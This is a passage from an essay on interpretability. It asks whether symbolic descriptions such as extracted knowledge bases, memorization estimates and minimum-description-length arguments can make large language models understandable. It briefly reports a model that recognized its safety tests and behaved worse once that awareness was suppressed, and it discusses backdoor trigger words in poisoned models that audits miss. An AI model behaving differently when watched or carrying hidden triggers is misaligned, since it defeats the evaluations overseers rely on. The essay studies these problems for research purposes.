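It could still help to organize a symbolic graph of the network. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used a fitted formula to construct the features of a sparse autoencoder, with one feature for each pair, such as "actor as subject". Their sentences have 77 nouns in two positions and five verbs, so there are 159 pairs, built from only 82 filler vectors and three role vectors. Because the features share these vectors, their names would share parts too. In three language models, a feature was more active when its pair was present than when it was absent in 95% to 99.9% of comparisons. The fit was far from complete, though, as the formula accounted for over 60%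 of the variation in these models' activations, compared with over 90% in models designed to represent whole sentences.

To account for the weights, researchers would have to add rules for building the structure and rules for using it. The sentence matrices show what such a rule could look like. Swapping the last two columns turns "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats":

```
 | 4  3  1 |        | 4  1  3 |
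 | 3  2  3 |   →    | 3  3  2 |
```

This works for any words. Swapping the last two numbers turns the subject role (1, 1, 0) into the object role (1, 0, 1) and vice versa, and leaves the verb role (0, 1, 1) unchanged. A single weight matrix can make this swap, and "exchange subject and object" would accurately describe that matrix. The network doesn't have to read out the words and write them back in new places. Smolensky had in mind operations of this kind, which relate whole patterns of activity to each other in one step.

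To find such a rule in GPT-OSS, researchers would have to locate the weights that change a word's role, express them in terms of the fitted role vectors, and check that editing them has the predicted effect on words left out of the analysis. This would be harder in real models than in the example because their attention and MLP layers are nonlinear. Huang and colleagues recovered programs that describe complete computations of this sort, but only for small transformers. McCoy and colleagues leave how networks build and process their structures to future work.

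The older dispute can't be settled without knowing how the weights process structured activations. Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that a theory of the mind's architecture has to specify the processes that operate on its representations. A network with structured activations could apply symbolic rules exactly, or it could balance many soft constraints, as Smolensky expected.

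## How long a symbolic description must be, and who could use it

Whether a network applies strict rules or balances soft constraints, a symbolic account of a large language model also has to contain what the model knows, such as who wrote which book and which river flows through which town. This is the basis of an argument that no such account could make a large model understandable:

1. A large language model stores a great deal of information that follows from no short rule.
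2. A faithful description of the model has to contain that information.
3. So every faithful description is extremely long.
4. No person can grasp a description that long.
5. Therefore no faithful description can make a large model understandable to a person.

The argument applies equally to graphs, rules, formulas and programs because it concerns only their length.

### Bits per parameter

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a transformer can store by training it on random strings. A random string has no pattern, so a model can predict it only by remembering it. Suppose a string has 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Writing it down takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A compression program that uses the trained model's predictions needs about

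−log₂ p(string)

bits, where p is the probability the model gives to the whole string. If that comes to 100 bits, the model must have supplied the other 604.

When Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. This capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models with 16-bit weights and 3.83 for models with 32-bit weights, so doubling the length of every weight added only 9%.

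Other estimates are mostly lower, because they depend on what a model has to memorize and how often it sees the material. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that transformers Allen-Zhu and Li trained on made-up facts stored 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) adds that storing the weights in 8 bits hardly changed the capacity, while 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per parameter for a small adapter added to an existing language model. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers that had to memorize random labels stored about 0.8 bits per parameter.

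One of Meta's Llama 3 models has 8 billion parameters. If each parameter can store 2 bits, the model can store 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. English prose carries roughly one bit of information per character, since much of each word is predictable, so writing out that much information could take 16 billion characters. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 60 years to read it all, or 30 years at 1 bit per parameter and 110 at 3.6 bits.

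A cleverer notation would not help much if the information were random. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ descriptions at least 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 can have such a description. However, the storage figures are capacities and don't show what a particular model has stored. When Morris and colleagues used real text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn patterns that apply to many passages. Some of the 2 gigabytes may therefore hold rules, which a good description could state briefly.

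### Writing out what a model knows

A group centred on TU Dresden has tried to extract language models' factual knowledge on a large scale. The researchers start by asking a model for all the facts it can give about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model answers in triples such as (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich), and the researchers then ask about each new name in the answers. *Epistemic Twins* (2026) proposes using such symbolic approximations to study a model without deciding in advance what to look for.

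*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the first large run, which used GPT-4o-mini. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1.

| Model | Triples | Entities | Share of sampled triples judged true | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
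| GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | – | $3,500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 75% | $14,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 94.5% | $6,992 |

The two accuracy figures aren't comparable because people checked the GPT-5.1 sample, whereas *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check the GPT-4.1 triples against search results. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that an automatic check of 1,000 GPT-5.1 triples found 92.8% true when the judge was also given a short description of each subject, but only 80% without the descriptions. For example, a triple about the 2005 film *Munich* can look false if it is read as being about the city.

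A faithful description of a model also has to include its mistakes. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) reports that GPT-6-Luna places the two wings of the Transamerica Pyramid in San Francisco near its base, though they are near the top. Correcting this error would make the knowledge base more accurate about the building but less faithful to the model.

Nobody knows how complete these knowledge bases are. Giordano and colleagues describe the extracted facts as a lower bound on a model's knowledge. When they asked Gemma 4 26B about San Francisco, it produced 63,900 facts in Spanish but only 51,200 in English. A rough calculation also suggests that the large runs missed much. Identifying one of 1.6 million entities takes about 21 bits, and identifying one of the 207,633 relations in the GPT-5.1 knowledge base takes about 18. A triple that links two entities therefore takes about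 60 bits, and 38.4 million of them take 0.3 gigabytes. Names, dates and other values add to this, but the Llama model could hold 2 gigabytes, and GPT-5.1 is probably much larger.

The extracted facts support the first premise, since no rule predicts which films an actor was in. They also show that a rule can make a description both shorter and less faithful. If Anna is Ben's spouse, then Ben is Anna's, so a knowledge base with that rule needs to store only one of the two triples. But Ghosh and colleagues found both directions for only 16% of the spouse triples from GPT-4.1. When they asked the model for the missing direction, it gave the right name in only 9 of 100 cases. The rule would therefore attribute to GPT-4.1 many facts that it can't produce when asked.

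### Consulting a long description

The fourth premise is true but matters less than it seems. People can use an encyclopedia without grasping all of it, because they look up only the articles they need. The website for the GPT-5.1 knowledge base works the same way. Users can follow links between entities or write queries in SPARQL, a language for searching graphs of facts.

Querying a knowledge base extracted from a model can also answer questions about the model that it answers badly when asked directly. Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many people it knew and got no useful answer. The GPT-4.1 knowledge base contains 1,200,692 people. ChatGPT also said it probably knew more about Chinese entities than Canadian ones, but the knowledge base has more than three times as many Canadian entities as Chinese ones. Such totals may depend on the extraction method as well as the model. The GPT-4.1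 knowledge base records more women than men, while the one from GPT-5.1 records about twice as many men as women.

But a knowledge base holds only facts, so it doesn't explain how a model forms a sentence, adds two numbers or refuses a request. The argument from size is less convincing for such procedures. Someone can understand how a model looks up capitals without knowing all the capitals, just as the three-line program for finding the most frequent token applies to every string. A procedure is easiest to understand this way if it is short and separate from the facts it uses, but networks may not separate them. In the classifier that compares a handwritten digit with ten average images, the procedure is trivial and nearly everything of interest is in the 7,840 grey values of those images. Even the one-layer language model had millions of helpful virtual weights.

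The second premise is true only of exact descriptions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a decomposition whose detail could be adjusted, from a short account of the most important subcomponents to a long one that recovers the model's full performance. They argue that leaving out circuits that are barely involved usually reduces predictive power only slightly and makes the description much shorter.

What a description can safely leave out depends on what people want to know. A trigger word that makes a poisoned model produce gibberish almost never occurs in ordinary text. The circuit for it contributes almost nothing to the model's average performance, so a description that is accurate on average could easily omit the circuit an auditor is looking for.

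### Minimum description length

The principle of minimum description length gives a standard for choosing between a short description and a detailed one. The best description is the one that minimizes

length of the rules + length of everything the rules get wrong or leave out

Suppose someone has to describe the plurals of 1,000 English nouns, and writing out a plural takes 30 bits. A plain list takes 30,000 bits. The rule "add -s" might take 100 bits and leave 50 exceptions. Each exception takes 10 bits to identify the noun and 30 for its plural, so the rule and its exceptions take 2,100 bits in total. A further rule that turns -y into -ies might take 200 bits and cover 20 exceptions, reducing the total to 1,500. But a 200-bit rule that covered only "man" and "woman" would replace 80 bits of exceptions, so listing those two is shorter.

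It matters whether a description of a neural network covers its activations, its parameters, or its computation. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders look for short descriptions of activations, while VPD looks for short descriptions of the parameters a network needs for each input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, and treat the length of the parameter description only as a proxy for the length of that one.

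The two lengths can differ greatly. Suppose a programmer sets a network's million weights with a random number generator. One line of code, with the generator's starting number, describes all of them exactly, but a reader can't tell from it what the network does. Suppose another network multiplies its input by a large random matrix and then by the inverse of that matrix. Its weights take many digits to write down, but the network only copies its input.

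There is also no general way to be sure that a description is the shortest one. The length of the shortest description is called Kolmogorov complexity, and Morris and colleagues note that no algorithm can compute it exactly. Failing to find a short program in a network therefore doesn't prove there is none.

### Large symbolic systems can be unreadable too

The GPT-5.1 knowledge base is symbolic in the useful sense, because it consists of discrete parts whose names refer to things in the world, but it is messy in places. Some of its 207,633 relations contain part of the fact in their name, as in the triple (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km), so anyone who wanted all the distances between towns would have to find a separate relation for each town. The knowledge base also lists 30 members of the eurozone, which has 21. A version that identified entities by name alone listed 365.

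Programmers manage software with millions of lines of code by dividing it into modules that interact in only a few specified ways, so someone repairing one module can ignore the inside of most others. Large rule bases often lack such boundaries. If any rule can apply whenever its conditions hold, adding a rule can change the effect of many others. Rewriting weights as rules or graph edges doesn't by itself create modules either.

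*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) argues that people are wrong to blame weight matrices for the difficulty of understanding AI. The essay makes three main claims:

- General intelligence probably needs huge numbers of simple connected units, since brains work this way and other approaches to AI have fallen behind.
- Matrices are the most readable version of such a system that anyone knows how to build. The units in a brain fire at different times, and with artificial neurons made of physical material, even reading the strength of a connection could be a major task.
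- Most of the difficulty comes from the subject matter. Any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to represent most of what people write about, so it would also be hard to understand.

One commenter on the essay called its argument self-defeating, because if interpretability can turn a network into a readable high-level program, people could in principle have written that program directly. 1a3orn answered that a program can exist even if the only way to find it is to train a network first. For example, every ReLU network has an equivalent decision tree, but methods that search for trees might never find it. The commenter replied that such a tree is not the relevant translation, because interpretability aims to recover the algorithm the network actually uses. Another participant pointed to chess programs, which played reasonably well with hand-written rules for evaluating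 positions before neural networks replaced those rules.

Another commenter agreed that easier alternatives probably don't exist, but thought the essay understated the difficulties that come from the networks themselves, such as superposition. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have discussed them more.

OpenAI's weight-sparse models are evidence for that commenter's view, because their circuits were much smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well. The subject matter was the same, so the difference in size must come from the models' structure. The subject matter sets a minimum length for an accurate description, and a network's structure can make the description much longer than that. Some replies recommend networks made of separate modules with deliberately narrow connections between them, as in software. 1a3orn also supports this, but expects limits to how modular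 an intelligent system can be.

### A complete account or useful parts

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses specific safety problems and measures progress on tasks with clear results. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had once hoped for much more. According to a summary by Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

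One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. The researchers judged the autoencoders by how well a small number of features could reconstruct a model's activations. The reconstructions improved, but the researchers couldn't tell what a given error meant for understanding the model. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

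Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers found a direction in its activations for this awareness and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need a description of the whole model to do this, just as Astra had not needed one to stop Qwen from looping.

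The DeepMind researchers don't say that complete reverse engineering is useless or should stop, and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and money. Some readers still thought the change was a mistake. One commenter on the announcement argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods now have to compete with methods that don't try to explain anything, so the work that scores best survives even if it doesn't improve anyone's understanding.

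Bushnaq and colleagues still want a complete account, which they hope to build up from explanations of single predictions. They expect to need automated methods for most of this work. So far, they have traced a few behaviours by hand in one small model.

The disagreement is partly about which questions matter most. In the Sonnet case, the researchers already suspected that the model recognized the tests, and a partial method was enough to investigate this. Partial methods cannot rule out other hidden behaviour, which a complete account is meant to do. But no complete account is available to anyone who has to decide this year whether a large model is safe to release, so they can only choose between partial methods and none.

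### AI systems as readers

The argument from size depends on the reader being a person. A language model would read the 16 billion characters as about 4 billion tokens, and the Llama model processed nearly 4,000 times as many during its training. A description that would take a person 60 years to read is therefore not especially long for a language model, although the model would have to read it in pieces and combine what it found.

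The website for the GPT-5.1 knowledge base already includes an AI agent that takes questions in plain English. When a user asks "What is Budapest known for?", the agent finds the entry for Budapest and the relation notableFor, writes a SPARQL query and runs it. The user can see each step, the query, and the entries the agent used.

Language models can already extract some information from raw weights, but a person can't easily check what they report. With a symbolic knowledge base, a person can check an answer by reading the query and a few triples, without reading the other 38 million. This confirms only that the answer agrees with the knowledge base, so researchers still have to show separately that the knowledge base agrees with the model. According to Giordano and colleagues, *Epistemic Twins* argues that such knowledge bases should eventually come with every model as a standard auditing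 aid.

A report that something is absent is much harder to check. If an AI auditor says a model has no hidden trigger, the auditor can't point to a few entries that prove it. People could test the auditor by planting triggers in some models and counting how many it finds. Astra never found the keyword in its tests on poisoned models, but it had only the raw weights, so the result doesn't show how well it would do with a good symbolic description.
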